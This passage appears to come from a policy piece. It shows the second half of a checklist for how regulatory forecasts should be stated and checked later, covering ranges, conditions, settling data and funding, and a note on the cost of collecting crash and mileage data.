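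5. A best estimate and a range for each factor and for the total, with the probability that the result will fall inside the range.
6. Any condition, such as a new law, and the chance that it will be met by a stated date.
7. The data that will settle the question, including mileage as well as crashes, and who will collect them.
8. Who paid for the forecast, and how the same forecaster's earlier ones turned out.

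The seventh item is the easiest to neglect because it costs money after approval. Two of the experts who reviewed OMB's draft suggested considering a requirement that major rules set up the necessary data collection from the start. Mesimäki's team had to get permission from 23 bodies to use Finland's emergency call records.
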